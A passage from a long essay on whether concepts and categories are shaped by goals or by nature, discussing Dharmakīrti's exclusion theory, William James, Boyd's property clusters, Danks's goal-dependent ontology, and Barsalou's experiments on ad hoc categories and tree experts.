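Uddyotakara, in the sixth century, and Kumārila, in the seventh, objected that exclusion is circular. If "cow" means "not non-cow", a learner has to understand "non-cow" first. But understanding "non-cow" requires understanding "cow", so the learner can't learn either word. Kumārila added that if the meanings of words are absences, nothing distinguishes one absence from another, and all words would mean the same thing.

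Dharmakīrti discusses the first objection using the example of trees, in verses that Mc Allister translates. He begins by arguing that his opponents face the same objection, which shows at most that everyone has the problem. Suppose a teacher who believes in treeness points and says "this is a tree". If the lesson separates trees from non-trees, the learner already needs to know what a non-tree is. If it does not, a learner who is later sent to find a tree has no reason to avoid rocks. His opponents answer that the teacher simply points at a tree and excludes nothing. Dharmakīrti replies that the teacher must mean either "this too is a tree" or "only this is a tree", and in both cases the learner has to know how to sort the other things.

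His positive answer is better. Before the lesson, certain things already cause the learner to make the same judgement, and other things do not. The learner sorts things by this response, then attaches the teacher's word to a distinction they have already drawn. Because rocks do not affect them as trees do, the learner does not need a concept of a non-tree. This also seems to answer Kumārila's point about synonyms, because different things cause the responses behind "cow" and "tree", even if absences are much alike.

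Modern scholars disagree about how far this succeeds. Tillemans says that the reply, in Pascale Hugon's presentation, is essentially the counter-attack. Bob Hale argues that the objection survives because the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts, so "non-non-blue" has to get its meaning from "blue". Hale's criticism seems right against Dignāga, for whom the content of the exclusion picks out the things a word applies to, but it has less force against Dharmakīrti. Tillemans explains that in Dharmakīrti's version, a causal chain connects the word to the things. The chain runs from blue objects through images and judgements to someone's saying "blue", and the double negation plays a comparatively minor part.

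Tillemans suggests that exclusion still serves to answer a worry about what exists. If someone asks what all blue things have in common, Dharmakīrti can say that it is only a negation and therefore nothing real. Thompson does not defend Dharmakīrti's denial that things really resemble one another, but he values exclusion because he thinks selectively ignoring differences may well be basic to how concepts work. This idea does not depend on the double negation, so the circularity objection does not refute it.

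### Why the herbs have like effects

Dharmakīrti denies that the herbs share even the power to lower a fever, which a believer in universals would cite to explain why they all do so. As Tillemans reports, he holds that powers are particulars too, and that one herb's way of curing a fever is not another's. The herbs have in common only that they differ from everything that cannot lower a fever. Dharmakīrti also observes that people judge things to be the same even when those things do not exist, as in dreams, so such a judgement does not prove that the things share a real property.

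The reply is consistent but incomplete. A chemist might find the same compound in several of the herbs. Dharmakīrti could answer that molecules are particulars too, and that each acts in its own way. But the chemist could predict that an untried plant containing the compound will lower a fever, while someone who knew only which plants had worked before could not. Dharmakīrti can say that these particulars have such effects by nature, but this doesn't explain why looking for the compound is a good way to find more of them.

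Someone who rejects universals can still accept that things really resemble one another, and such resemblances would help explain why different plants reduce fever. The similarity account may therefore be partly right. People focus on this effect because they want to get rid of a fever, but which plants produce it may depend on similarities that exist whatever people want.

### Causal power or human aims

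Dharmakīrti calls what makes a thing real arthakriyā. Kriyā means action, but artha can mean an object or an aim, and translators disagree about which sense matters. Tillemans translates one much-discussed verse as saying that whatever has "causal powers" really exists. John Dunne's translation, which Thompson quotes beside it, has "that which is capable of telic function", where "telic" means directed at an end. In *Foundations of Dharmakīrti's Philosophy*, Dunne (2004) distinguishes two senses of the term and discusses the primacy of human aims in what makes a cognition a source of knowledge.

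For Prueitt, too, the primary function of concepts is to identify two things as the same because, in a creature's experience, such things have had the same effect in relation to its goals. She can point to Dharmakīrti's remark that "particular words are applied to a particular situation for a particular purpose". He also asks what the point is of examining something that cannot help us reach our goal.

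In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti*, Tillemans objects to the goal-centred reading of arthakriyā. Dharmakīrti often uses the term for purely physical or biological powers, such as a seed's power to produce a sprout, and for the power of one mental state to produce another, though commentators sometimes explain it by human goals, such as heating food over a fire. In Tillemans's view, anything real must be able to cause something, "relevant to human life or not".

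The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tillemans explains what makes a seed real, and seeds would sprout even without farmers. Prueitt explains why a farmer treats many different seeds as the same. One can accept both explanations, and the passages fit this fairly well, since the remark about purposes concerns words and the example of sprouts concerns things. The explanations would conflict if Prueitt thought that things have only the powers somebody wants, but she says that useful concepts must track the powers things actually have.

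Still, it matters for the four claims whether a category needs an effect that someone wants or any effect will do, though the selection claim holds either way.

The learning claim gets more support if the effects must be ones the creature wants. Imprints would then record how things served its past goals, and creatures with different standing goals would end up with different categories. If any effect will do, a child with no use for seeds could still learn to group them by watching them sprout.

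Whether a change of goal moves a category's boundary depends on which effects set that boundary. Suppose a farmer groups animals by whether they give milk and later needs animals to pull a plough. If the effect the farmer wants sets the boundary, the new goal moves it. *States as goal-directed concepts* puts a related idea into mathematical form. If effects in general are enough, the boundary can stay where it is while people's goals change, and shared language can help to keep it there. Tillemans points out that, on Dharmakīrti's theory, a speaker could in principle use "blue" for the colour of chocolate, but has practical reasons to follow the inherited convention.

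On any reading, Dharmakīrti accepts half of the goals-only claim, that there are no natural kinds. But he accepts it because he thinks only particulars are real, not because of goals. The other half, that minds group things only for a goal, does not follow even from Prueitt's account, in which habit and the body also shape concepts.

Thompson comes closest to making interests universal. He suggests that people take an implicit interest in blue merely by orienting towards and attending to it. Perhaps they do, but this interest is hard to describe without mentioning blue, so it cannot explain why people have the category.

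## Purposes and kinds in nature, from William James to current philosophy of science

The American philosopher and psychologist William James also tied concepts to what people want. Dharmakīrti had started from the idea that no two things share a real property, whereas James started from the idea that everything has endless properties and that people can attend to only a few of them at a time.

### James on essences

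James's main example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) is the sheet of paper he is writing on. While he writes, he has to think of it as a surface to write on. If he wanted to light a fire and had nothing else to hand, he would have to think of it as something that burns. The sheet is also thin, American, eight inches by ten, and a furlong east of a certain stone in his neighbour's field. He concludes that "there is no property ABSOLUTELY essential to any one thing". In his view, people call a property a thing's essence when it matters so much to their interests that they can neglect the others.

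James thought that people need essences to reason, and he divided reasoning into three parts. Suppose a cold person has a sheet of paper (S). They notice that it can burn (M), remember that burning things give off heat (P), and conclude that the sheet can give them heat. James called the ability to notice M "sagacity" and the ability to recall what M brings with it "learning". A person's interests affect which M they should notice, so someone with no use for heat would do better to pick out another property.

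Some of the interests in James's examples are lasting goals. An army's supply officer cares how much a man eats, a general cares how far the man can march, and a chair-maker cares what shape he is. Other interests are momentary, since the properties that matter "vary from man to man and from hour to hour".

James expected readers to object that the sheet is really paper and only happens to burn. He answered that they had merely picked the property that suits the purpose of naming it, or the manufacturer's purpose of selling it. Everyday names seem to capture what things really are because the purposes they serve hardly ever change.

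He took the same view of water, which he said is no more deeply H-O-H than it is something that dissolves sugar or quenches thirst. This seems to overlook a difference between these descriptions, since water's structure helps explain why it dissolves sugar, but its quenching thirst does not explain its structure. James could reply that explaining things is one more purpose, and he did say that chemists prefer H-O-H because it is useful for deduction. But he would still need to say why this description is so useful to people whose other purposes differ.

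William James wrote that some properties "hunt in couples", so that finding one is a sign of the other. If they did not, nobody could infer anything about heat from noticing that paper can burn, and reasoning would be impossible. A person's interests determine which property they pick out, but not which other properties follow from it. James therefore thought that the world has some structure of its own, even though he called classification a purely "teleological" weapon of the mind, meaning one directed at ends.

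But James doubted that any one set of concepts could capture that structure. In *William James's Naturalistic Account of Concepts and His 'Rejection of Logic'*, Jackman (2018) reads him as holding that people need several models of the world, which contradict each other if taken literally. A simple model can also be more useful than an accurate one. In Jackman's example, a frog that treats every small flying object as food will sometimes swallow a pellet, but a frog that checked more carefully might miss more flies.

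### Categories that support induction

Many philosophers of science give the world a larger role. In their view, the members of a good category share causes, so what people learn from some members probably holds for the rest. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, develops this view from a difficulty in the work of the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke held that nature makes things alike or different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding".

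The difficulty concerns induction, or reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Suppose every sample of some metal so far has dissolved in a certain acid because of its hidden structure. This is a reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if it probably has a similar structure. If people defined the metal however they liked, they would have no reason to think it did, and their past observations would not support even a guess. Anyone who wants to learn from samples therefore has to define the kind partly by how the world actually is.

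Boyd's own account is that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Such a kind has two parts:

1. A cluster of properties that often occur together, though a member may lack some of them.
2. The mechanisms that cause them to occur together.

His main example is a biological species. Its members tend to share anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and in species that reproduce sexually, interbreeding helps to keep these together. The account does not require a sharp boundary. While one species is splitting into two, some populations fall in between, and Boyd argues that a definition that assigned each of them to one species or the other would hide what evolutionary theory explains.

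Dogs fit this account well, but things useful for warmth do not. A campfire, a blanket and a dog all warm people, yet no common mechanism gives them a cluster of other properties, so someone who learns that rain puts out the campfire cannot infer anything about the dog from it.

Boyd also leaves room for purposes, describing natural kinds as fitting the demands of both "our projects" and nature. How closely a definition should follow the world depends on how much people use it to explain and predict. The definition of "gene" should have few conventional features, whereas that of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary. The definition of being legally married in New York State falls between them, because the law relies on consent, which matters for explaining behaviour, but also on having a properly ordained member of the clergy, which is much more arbitrary. In 2003 Boyd went further, writing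 that natural kinds are features of how human practice engages with the rest of the world, not of the world outside that practice.

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, say that Boyd's account is becoming the received view but object that it neglects many kinds. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, replace Boyd's stable clusters with systems that develop along characteristic paths. They too conclude that both the world and practical, value-laden considerations shape scientific categories.

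Boyd's view is compatible with the learning claim, but it is less clear whether it supports the boundary claim. If the mechanisms determine where a cluster ends, a change of aims would only lead researchers to study a different cluster. If several mechanisms overlap, researchers may have to choose which ones matter, and their aims could then affect the boundary.

### Two best theories of the same domain

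Perhaps scientists with different aims would still end up with the same list of objects, if each group had the best possible theory. Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that they might not. (A theory's ontology is the set of things that exist according to the theory.) The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can find out directly which higher-level objects the world contains, so people rely on their best scientific theories to tell them.
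2. Which theory is best depends partly on the goal. For example, one theory may be better for predicting what will happen, and another for predicting the results of an intervention.
3. So two theories of the same domain can each be best for a reasonable scientific goal and yet posit incompatible objects.

Even a reasoner with no cognitive limits could face this problem if it had to infer the world's objects from evidence. Danks's argument does not depend on the limits of human thinking, or on anyone's values or social position.

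One way out would be to combine all the goals into a single score and count as real whatever the highest-scoring theory posits. Danks knows of no concrete proposal of this kind and doubts that anyone could justify a particular weighting of the goals, which would probably have to vary between contexts and domains. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that one theory might be best for every goal. Danks notes that the philosopher Philip Kitcher leaves that possibility open.

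Danks's first case study concerns constructed causal systems. Researchers often combine many raw measurements into a few variables, as a teacher combines a hundred answers into a test score. Danks asks which constructed variables best predict some target when researchers only observe, and which do so when they intervene. He argues from simulations and theoretical analysis that these two goals can require incompatible sets of variables. The analysis draws on a 2013 dissertation by S. E. Fancsali, who tried several versions of the second goal, such as predicting the target's value after an intervention or how much it would change. The incompatibility did not depend on the version.

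An invented example with a stove shows how the two goals can differ. Let F be the warming, in degrees, that the fuel should produce. The room's actual warming is T = F + U, where U is the effect of draughts and sunshine. A thermometer shows M = T + V, where V is its error. F, U and V vary independently, and U and V each have mean 0 and variance 1.

Someone who estimates T from the fuel alone has an average squared error of 1. They can do better with a constructed variable, the average of the fuel and thermometer figures:

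C = (F + M)/2 = F + (U + V)/2

C differs from T by (V − U)/2, so its average squared error is 1/2, and no other weighting of F and M does better. But C is a poor guide for someone who wants to heat the room, and the right variable for that goal is F. Adding enough fuel for 2 more degrees raises both C and the room's temperature by 2. Warming the thermometer with a match until it reads 4 degrees higher also raises C by 2, but the room stays cold.

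Work on causal inference treats this as a general problem. According to *The problem of variable choice* (2016), many methods reach different conclusions about what causes what depending on which variables a researcher uses. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses the proposal that researchers should use a variable to study an effect only if it is clear what intervening on that variable would involve. C fails this test because "raise C by 2" could mean adding fuel or holding up a match.

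The stove example also suggests a limit to Danks's argument. Someone who knows that fuel heats the room and the room heats the thermometer can answer both questions with one theory. For them, C and F are two summaries of the same system rather than rival claims about what exists. The argument is more convincing when nobody has the fuller theory.

The second case study is closer to that situation. Climate scientists use indices that summarise conditions in particular regions of the ocean, partly to study how the ocean affects distant weather on land. No coastline separates one stretch of open water from the next, so researchers have to decide where to draw the regions. Danks argues that different scientific goals lead to incompatible ontologies here too. Since nobody can yet intervene directly on an ocean index, researchers have to infer its effects from observations.

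This example is hard to dismiss as artificial, because researchers were really trying to find the right regions. Still, the water has the same temperature and currents however anyone divides it. Danks concedes that his argument may not persuade someone who thinks every higher-level object is just the sum of its parts.

*How data choices shape our understanding of the ocean regions* (Plymouth Marine Laboratory, 2026) reports a study that applied machine-learning clustering to three-dimensional ocean models and found that the resulting regions can differ with the choice of data. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of goals, because two researchers with the same goal could choose different data, and one of them might have chosen badly.

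### Goals inside scientific concepts

Danks uses goals to choose between theories. *Scientific Practice, Conceptual Change, and the Nature of Concepts* (Brigandt, 2006) makes the goal part of the concept. It gives a scientific concept three components: what the concept refers to, the inferences scientists draw with it, and the epistemic goal they pursue by using it, meaning what they want to know or explain. Brigandt includes the goal in order to explain how scientists can rationally change a concept's meaning. A change is rational if it helps them meet the goal.

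Brigandt's example is homology, the relation between corresponding body parts in different species. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous, as are the individual bones in them. In the eighteenth century, anatomists usually gave parts of different animals the same name only if the parts were alike in form and function, so they matched parts only between fairly close relatives. In the early nineteenth century, Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire and others began to match parts by their position relative to other parts. Embryologists also matched parts that develop from the same precursors.

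The new concept helped anatomists find things they had missed, such as bones that are fused in the human skull and recognisable as separate only in embryos or other species. It also let them describe a part such as the cerebrum in general terms that hold for vertebrates as different as fish and mammals. After Darwin, biologists redefined homologous parts as those derived from the same part in a common ancestor. On Brigandt's account, this redefinition changed the concept's meaning but could be rational, because the concept's goal sets the standard for judging such changes.

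In this example, the anatomists' goal led them away from function. A wing and a flipper do different things, and people who wanted to fly or swim would not group them together. If comparing species counts as a goal like any other, homology supports the goal account against the function account. The earlier worry about counting prediction as a goal applies here too, but Brigandt partly avoids it by giving each concept its own goal, which one can compare with the goals of other concepts.

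In *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, De Benedetto (2024) makes the stronger psychological claim that several important scientific concepts, including force, gene and hardness, are goal-derived concepts like "things to take on vacation". In his view, twentieth-century philosophers of science implicitly treated them as taxonomic concepts like "dog" because they assumed that a theoretical term keeps the same meaning throughout a theory, that a thing falls under the term because of its properties, and that the term's main function is to represent something. De Benedetto draws on later pragmatist work that questions all three assumptions.

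Hardness is plausibly a goal-dependent concept. Engineers often test a metal by pressing a hard point into it, while mineralogists may test a stone by seeing what scratches it, and these tests suit different practical needs. But a concept that varies with context is not necessarily derived from a goal, as Barsalou pointed out about everyday concepts. To show that the concept of a gene depends on goals, one would have to show that a different goal would lead scientists with the same evidence to count different things as genes.

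Boyd also uses "gene" as an example, but of a kind whose definition should depend little on convention. The two views are not directly opposed, because De Benedetto writes about mental representations and Boyd about categories. Biologists might learn and use a goal-derived concept whose members still form a real causal cluster, so evidence about how scientists think would not show whether genes are a natural kind.

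### From "chosen for a purpose" to "not real"

For James, choosing categories for a purpose did not make them unreal. He wrote that a sheet of paper "is really all that it is", which includes being combustible and being a writing surface. A person who wants a fire has a reason to group the paper with dry leaves, but both would burn whether or not anyone wanted a fire. James thought that all true ways of conceiving a thing are equally true.

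The history of homology also counts against the inference. Anatomists before Darwin grouped body parts to compare species, and some explained the correspondences as a geometric blueprint in the mind of God. By the 1850s they had found so many homologies that their work became one of the main reasons biologists accepted common ancestry. They had chosen the grouping for a purpose, and it turned out to follow a shared cause they did not yet know about.

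Categories of people are a harder case, because classifying people can change them. A school might label a child as gifted, give the child extra lessons, and then find that the child does better. Ian Hacking argued that where such feedback exists, the divisions depend on human classification and not on nature. Boyd replies that classifying affects the world only through ordinary causes, which in this example are the teachers and the lessons.

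Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes the theory of property clusters but resists extending natural kinds to human kinds. Boyd seems right that an effect of classification can be as real as any other. But feedback can make a category less useful for induction, and supporting induction was the point of having natural kinds. If the label "gifted" changes how children are taught, earlier findings about gifted children may no longer hold.

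Choosing categories for a purpose implies only that, if different purposes call for different divisions, there may be no single correct division. Often this is harmless, since a dog can be both a mammal and a source of warmth. It is more troubling in Danks's cases, where each theory's objects are supposed to be the objects of the same domain. Danks claims only that all these objects deserve some kind of status, not that they must all be real. The second half of the goals-only claim, that the world has no groupings of its own, would need a separate argument.

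### Purposes other than prediction

In the 2014 essay "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends categories that serve practical and even emotional purposes. He imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon is not mistaken about whales, because he uses the Hebrew word *dag* for finned creatures that live in the sea, which he groups together so that the same officials can deal with all of them. Alexander also compares categories to national borders, which countries may draw around a tomb for sentimental reasons without getting any geography wrong. He applies this to gender, arguing that transgender people should be counted as the gender they identify with because this can spare them great suffering.

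Zack M. Davis, a programmer and blogger, disagreed in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019). Davis accepts that an agent's values determine which properties it cares about, but argues that its categories should then follow from how things cluster on those properties, which does not depend on its values. Someone may not care about the colour of ducks, but redefining "white" to include a black duck would only deceive them and would not help them deal with ducks. Davis compares this to wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure.

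The two agree about Solomon's whales. Solomon cares about fins and living in the sea, and on those properties whales do belong with herring. The two disagree about purposes that favour a particular answer without selecting any properties. James quotes a student, R. W. Black, who mistook a portrait of Shakespeare for one of Hawthorne. Both men had bald foreheads, moustaches and flowing hair. But calling the portrait "Hawthorne" would serve no purpose except the wish that it be Hawthorne, and Black thought such a classification is rightly called fanciful.

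Davis is right about words that people use for prediction. Applying such a word more widely to please someone will mislead listeners who expect certain things of whatever it covers, unless they also learn to expect less. But some words have other uses. When a legislature changes who can marry, it gives the newly married couples new rights, much as a treaty creates a new border, rather than making a false prediction about them. Words for gender both carry expectations and affect how people treat one another, so neither the comparison with borders nor the argument about clusters settles how to use them. Cailin O'Connor's models of signalling are relevant because the payoffs of communication in them help to determine which things share a word.

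The harm done by mistakes can also move a boundary, even when everyone makes the same predictions. Suppose a forager sorts mushrooms into those to eat and those to throw away. Eating a poisonous one does 100 units of harm, and throwing away an edible one does 1. If p is the probability that a mushroom is poisonous, the forager should throw it away when 100p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 1/101 (about 1 percent). If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50 percent.

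Davis could answer that the forager's category is "too risky to eat", not "poisonous", and that nobody should confuse the two. That seems correct, but "too risky to eat" is still a category, and its boundary depends on what the forager stands to lose. Most of the discarded mushrooms may be edible, and the forager may still have been right that each one was too risky to eat.

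## Categories made to serve a goal

The forager's category "too risky to eat" is an invented example. Psychologists had to run experiments to find out whether people really use such categories, and whether they work like "bird" or "fruit". Barsalou ran several with ad hoc categories that most people rarely think about. One possibility was that such a category is just a list whose items are all equally good members.

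### Better and worse members

In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates read eight category names, each with a short story. In one story, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas. The students then saw six options, including moving to the mountains of Mexico, moving to Reno and staying put. They circled the options they considered ways to escape being killed by the Mafia, then ranked all six from best example to worst. Agreement between their rankings averaged .87 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Part of this agreement came from telling members apart from non-members, but the students also agreed on the order of the clear members (.54).

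Four of the eight sets included borderline options, such as moving to Reno. Students agreed less about which options belonged in those sets (.79, against .97 in the others), but they agreed about as much on the rankings. So people can rank options the same way and still disagree about where the category ends.

Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as fruit and furniture. Twelve students rated how typical various members were, and the average correlation between two students' ratings was .56 for the ad hoc categories and .50 for the common ones. Another twelve students ranked the same members, with agreement of .54 for the ad hoc categories and .57 for the common ones. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Agreement was moderate for both kinds of category, even though the students had probably never thought about the ad hoc ones before.

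But some of these categories, such as things that float, things that have a smell and things that can fall on your head, have little to do with goals. In this experiment, no story gave anyone a reason to care about them. The results show that a category can have better and worse members without being familiar or having many correlated features, but not that goals produce the differences between members.

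### Weak traces in memory

Ad hoc categories did differ from common ones in memory. When 20 students wrote down the first four examples that came to mind, together they produced an average of 20 different examples for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one. For a common category, 84 percent of the students gave the most popular example, compared with 56 percent for an ad hoc category.

In another experiment, 36 students were split into three groups, and each student studied 48 words in 12 sets of four. One group's sets came from common categories and another's from ad hoc categories, with the category's name shown before each set. The third group's sets were random. The table shows what they later recalled without hints.

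| | Common | Ad hoc | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| Sets with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 9.42 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Words recalled from each of those sets (of 4) | 2.94 | 2.72 | 2.15 |

An ad hoc category helped students recall the rest of a set once they had remembered one word from it. But it didn't help them remember that first word, since they recalled at least one word from exactly as many sets as students who had studied random words. When Barsalou gave the category names as hints, students recalled at least one word from an average of 10.75 of the 12 ad hoc sets.

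Practice can change this. After reading a list of words, people usually know roughly how many fruits or animals were on it, even if nobody told them to count. Brian Ross and Barsalou found that people could not do this for ad hoc categories at first, but after a week of using the categories repeatedly, they were as accurate as for common ones. This supports the learning claim, at least for categories that people need repeatedly, like the weekly traveller's.

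### How a context makes the grouping visible

Barsalou gave 24 students sets of four items and asked them to name a category that covered all four. One set was getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school, and the category was ways to make friends. Half of the students first read a story, which for this set was about a man who had moved to the west coast over a year earlier and still had no good friends there.

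The stories raised students' ratings of how easy the ad hoc categories were to find from 4.29 to 6.33 out of 7, which was not reliably lower than the rating for common categories. For birds, fruit and sports, the stories made no difference to how easily students found the category. The stories also increased agreement among students. Twelve students' labels for one set expressed nearly six different ideas without a story and just over two with one.

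Barsalou thinks it is useful that these categories don't come to mind until someone needs them. A person who thought of "emergency firewood" and "fits in the trunk of a car" every time they saw a chair would be badly distracted.

The experiment supports the selection claim, but it gave the students no goal of their own; they only read about someone who needed friends in California. The story also nearly gave them the answer, since in it Martin could not think of a good friend and had decided to do something about it. A hint that mentioned no goal might have worked just as well.

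### Averages and ideals

On the prototype model, the best members of a category are those closest to its central tendency, meaning its average or most common features. In the 1970s, Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the members of common categories that people judge most typical also share the most features with other members. For a goal-derived category, the best members might instead be those closest to an ideal, the feature value that would serve the goal best.

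Suppose a camper has four ways of keeping warm, which raise the temperature of a sleeping bag by 1, 2, 2 and 7 degrees. The average is 3 degrees, so the two that add 2 degrees are closest to it and the one that adds 7 is furthest away. The most effective method is therefore the worst example of the category if typicality depends on closeness to the average, but the best if it depends on closeness to the ideal.

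In his 1981 dissertation, Barsalou found that resemblance to other members did not predict typicality at all in categories that cut across correlated features. In "things not to eat on a diet", for example, foods became more typical as their calories increased. In the 1983 paper, he explained this with the same comparison process that applies to common categories. People compare a food with the category's concept, but the concept contains only features that matter to the goal, so all other features have a weight of zero. This is one explanation for unequal weights, but only in categories that a goal defines.

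In 1985 he tested three predictors of typicality together, in both common and goal-derived categories. The third was frequency of instantiation, or how often people meet something as a member of the category. This differs from general familiarity, since nearly everyone is familiar with dogs but few people often use one to keep warm. Because the predictors overlap, he used partial correlations, which measure how closely one predictor is related to typicality when the others are held constant.

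Central tendency predicted typicality in the common categories but not in the goal-derived ones, while ideals and frequency of instantiation predicted it in both. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) illustrates the goal-derived case with "clothes to wear in the snow". A down jacket is the best example because it is warmest, not because it resembles the other clothes. Among the common categories, vegetables were more typical the more nutritious people thought they were, but central tendency was the stronger predictor in all the common categories.

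A correlation doesn't show what causes what. People might think of spinach as nutritious because it seems like a very typical vegetable. To test for causation, Barsalou taught people new categories in the same study's second experiment, varying how often a member appeared and how close it came to an ideal. Both affected typicality, and which mattered depended on the context.

### Plans with open slots

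These results concern categories that an experimenter had already named. In 1983 Barsalou said that one of the hardest problems was explaining how a goal makes particular features relevant, and he expected the answer to come from a theory of problem solving. In 1991 he proposed an explanation. A person who plans an activity starts from a frame, an outline of the activity with open slots such as where, when and with what. The person adds constraints, which a filler has to meet, and optimisations, which make one filler better than another. The refined slot then works as a concept, and the things that could fill it form an ad hoc category.

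Take someone planning to camp in the woods in January, with the six objects from the first table to choose from:

1. The frame for a camping trip has slots for a place, a date, companions, a shelter and a way to keep warm at night.
2. The camper fills some slots first, choosing a small tent and a site an hour's walk from the road.
3. These choices constrain the warmth slot. Whatever fills it has to be safe inside a tent and has to get to the site without a car.
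4. The camper adds an optimisation, which is to get as much warmth as possible for the weight carried.
5. The blanket, the hot-water bottle and the dog meet the constraints. The campfire gives the most heat but is not safe in a tent. The torch gives no useful heat, and the plastic bottle might soften if someone filled it with boiling water.
6. The dog does well on the optimisation because it carries itself. Choosing the hot-water bottle would open a new slot, for something to heat water with, and the campfire could fill that one from outside the tent.

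The optimisation also defines the category's ideal, which is something that produces a great deal of heat and weighs nothing. No such object exists, but the camper can still rank the three candidates by how close they come to it. If the camper chose a hut with a stove instead of a tent, the constraints would change and firewood would join the category, even though the goal would still be to keep warm.

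People can keep a useful slot in a frame and name it. Barsalou's examples include "buyer" and "payment", which are slots in the frame for buying something.

The account assumes that people already have other concepts. The camper needs to know what tents and dogs are before they can use the warmth slot. People also need existing concepts to find candidates. Barsalou suggested in 1983 that someone looking for a restaurant with a view of the sunset goes through restaurants they already know, perhaps Indian ones and then seafood ones, and checks which have large windows facing west. This sensibly explains how people make new categories out of old ones, but it can't explain how they get all their categories, as the goals-only claim would require.

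### Tree experts

Trees are a harder test of whether goals shape categories. Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997) gave 24 experts from the Chicago area, including the landscapers and botanists mentioned earlier, cards with the names of 48 kinds of tree. They asked the experts to "put together the trees that go together by nature", then to merge their groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones. The number of steps between two trees in the resulting hierarchy measured how different an expert took them to be.

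Lynch and colleagues report that the taxonomists' sorts correlated at .97 with scientific classification and contained no groups based on a goal. Landscapers made the most goal-based groups, including street trees and ornamental trees, even though they were asked to group trees that go together by nature. For maintenance workers, who plant, prune and remove trees in parks, the main such group was weed trees, which grow where nobody wants them and tend to have weak wood. Most groups across all the experts still followed botany or the trees' form. When landscapers had to reason about unfamiliar properties of trees, they relied on scientifically relevant features rather than their working categories. They evidently had both sets of categories and used whichever suited the task, as the selection claim implies.

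Lynch and colleagues asked the same 24 experts and 20 undergraduates to rate how good an example of a tree each of the 48 kinds was. For the experts as a group, the ratings had partial correlations of −.59 with weediness, .54 with height and .35 with central tendency. Squaring these figures shows that the three predictors account for about 35, 29 and 12 percent of the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained. Lynch and colleagues mistakenly treat the unsquared figures as percentages of variance. All the predictors together explained 69 percent of the variation, and still explained 65 percent when central tendency was left out.

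The next table gives the partial correlations for each occupation. A positive number means that trees with more of the feature were better examples.

| | Similarity to other trees | Height | Weediness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance workers (10) | .31 | .26 | −.55 |
| Landscapers (9) | .22 | .57 | −.45 |
| Taxonomists (5) | .09 | .60 | −.50 |

For maintenance workers, height was not a reliable predictor. For landscapers and taxonomists, similarity to other trees was not.

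Lynch and colleagues conclude that goal-related experience can shape the internal structure of a taxonomic category. Their results are evidence against the idea that typicality is always closeness to an average, but they show the effect of goals less clearly. Height was the strongest predictor of typicality for two of the three groups, and the researchers could not say which goal it serves. Shade is a possibility, but the experts rarely mentioned it. If nobody can name a goal that height serves, tall trees should be considered extreme examples of the category rather than ideal ones.

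Weediness fits better, since weed trees make work for people who look after streets and parks. But the taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education, marked weedy trees down about as much as the others did, even though they had made no group of weed trees. The three groups' ratings also correlated with one another at .75 to .81. If each expert's own standing goals set the ratings, the occupations should differ more. Perhaps the experts share a professional opinion of weed trees, whatever their own work requires.

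Short trees make poor examples, but the heights don't quite fit the paper's claim that the best examples are trees of extreme height. The 48 kinds average about 51 feet. The experts' five best examples, led by the white oak and the sugar maple, average 65 feet, while the five worst average 22. But the two tallest kinds, the eastern cottonwood at 88 feet and the little-leaf linden at 85, ranked only 29th and 22nd. The cottonwood's rank could be explained by its being a notorious weed, but no expert had put the linden in a weed group.

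This may have a cause unrelated to goals. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height helps separate trees from shrubs, since there is otherwise no sharp boundary between them. *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* develops a more general account, in which people learn a category by contrasting it with competing categories and then remember its members as more extreme than they were. Changing only the response options distorted people's memory of new categories, energy sources and political groups. On this account, whether average or extreme members seem typical depends on the contrast. However, taller trees were better examples across the whole range of heights, not only near the border with shrubs, which does not fit a simple version of the account.

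The undergraduates' ratings followed how familiar they were with each kind of tree (partial correlation .88), rather than averages or ideals. That familiarity was partly with the trees' names. Few students had heard of the Amur maple, which is about 17 feet tall and ranked 46th among the experts, but they rated it the best example of all, presumably because it is called a maple. Lynch and colleagues did not directly measure which trees the students found similar and used scientific classification instead, so they can't rule out that similarity mattered to the students.

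Scott Atran found a clearer case of ideals among the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala. He compared the birds people called "true" birds with those most similar to other birds on average. For students in Michigan, both were small perching birds such as sparrows. The Itzaj also found perching birds most similar to other birds, but they chose the wild turkey as a true bird, explaining that it has tasty meat and is extremely beautiful. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* reports that experts and people in non-Western cultures often rate typicality by ideals, and that the ideals differ between cultures. The turkey's meat, at least, is plainly connected with a goal. But "true" may not mean "typical", since someone might call a champion a true athlete without thinking that most athletes are like that.

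### Whether ideal members are typical

The wording also matters in the tree study, which asked for good examples. Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel (2006), in *Ideals Aren't Always Typical*, showed that judgements of how good an exemplar is can differ from judgements of how typical it is. An expert who gives the tree of heaven a low rating may mean that it is a bad tree rather than an unusual one.

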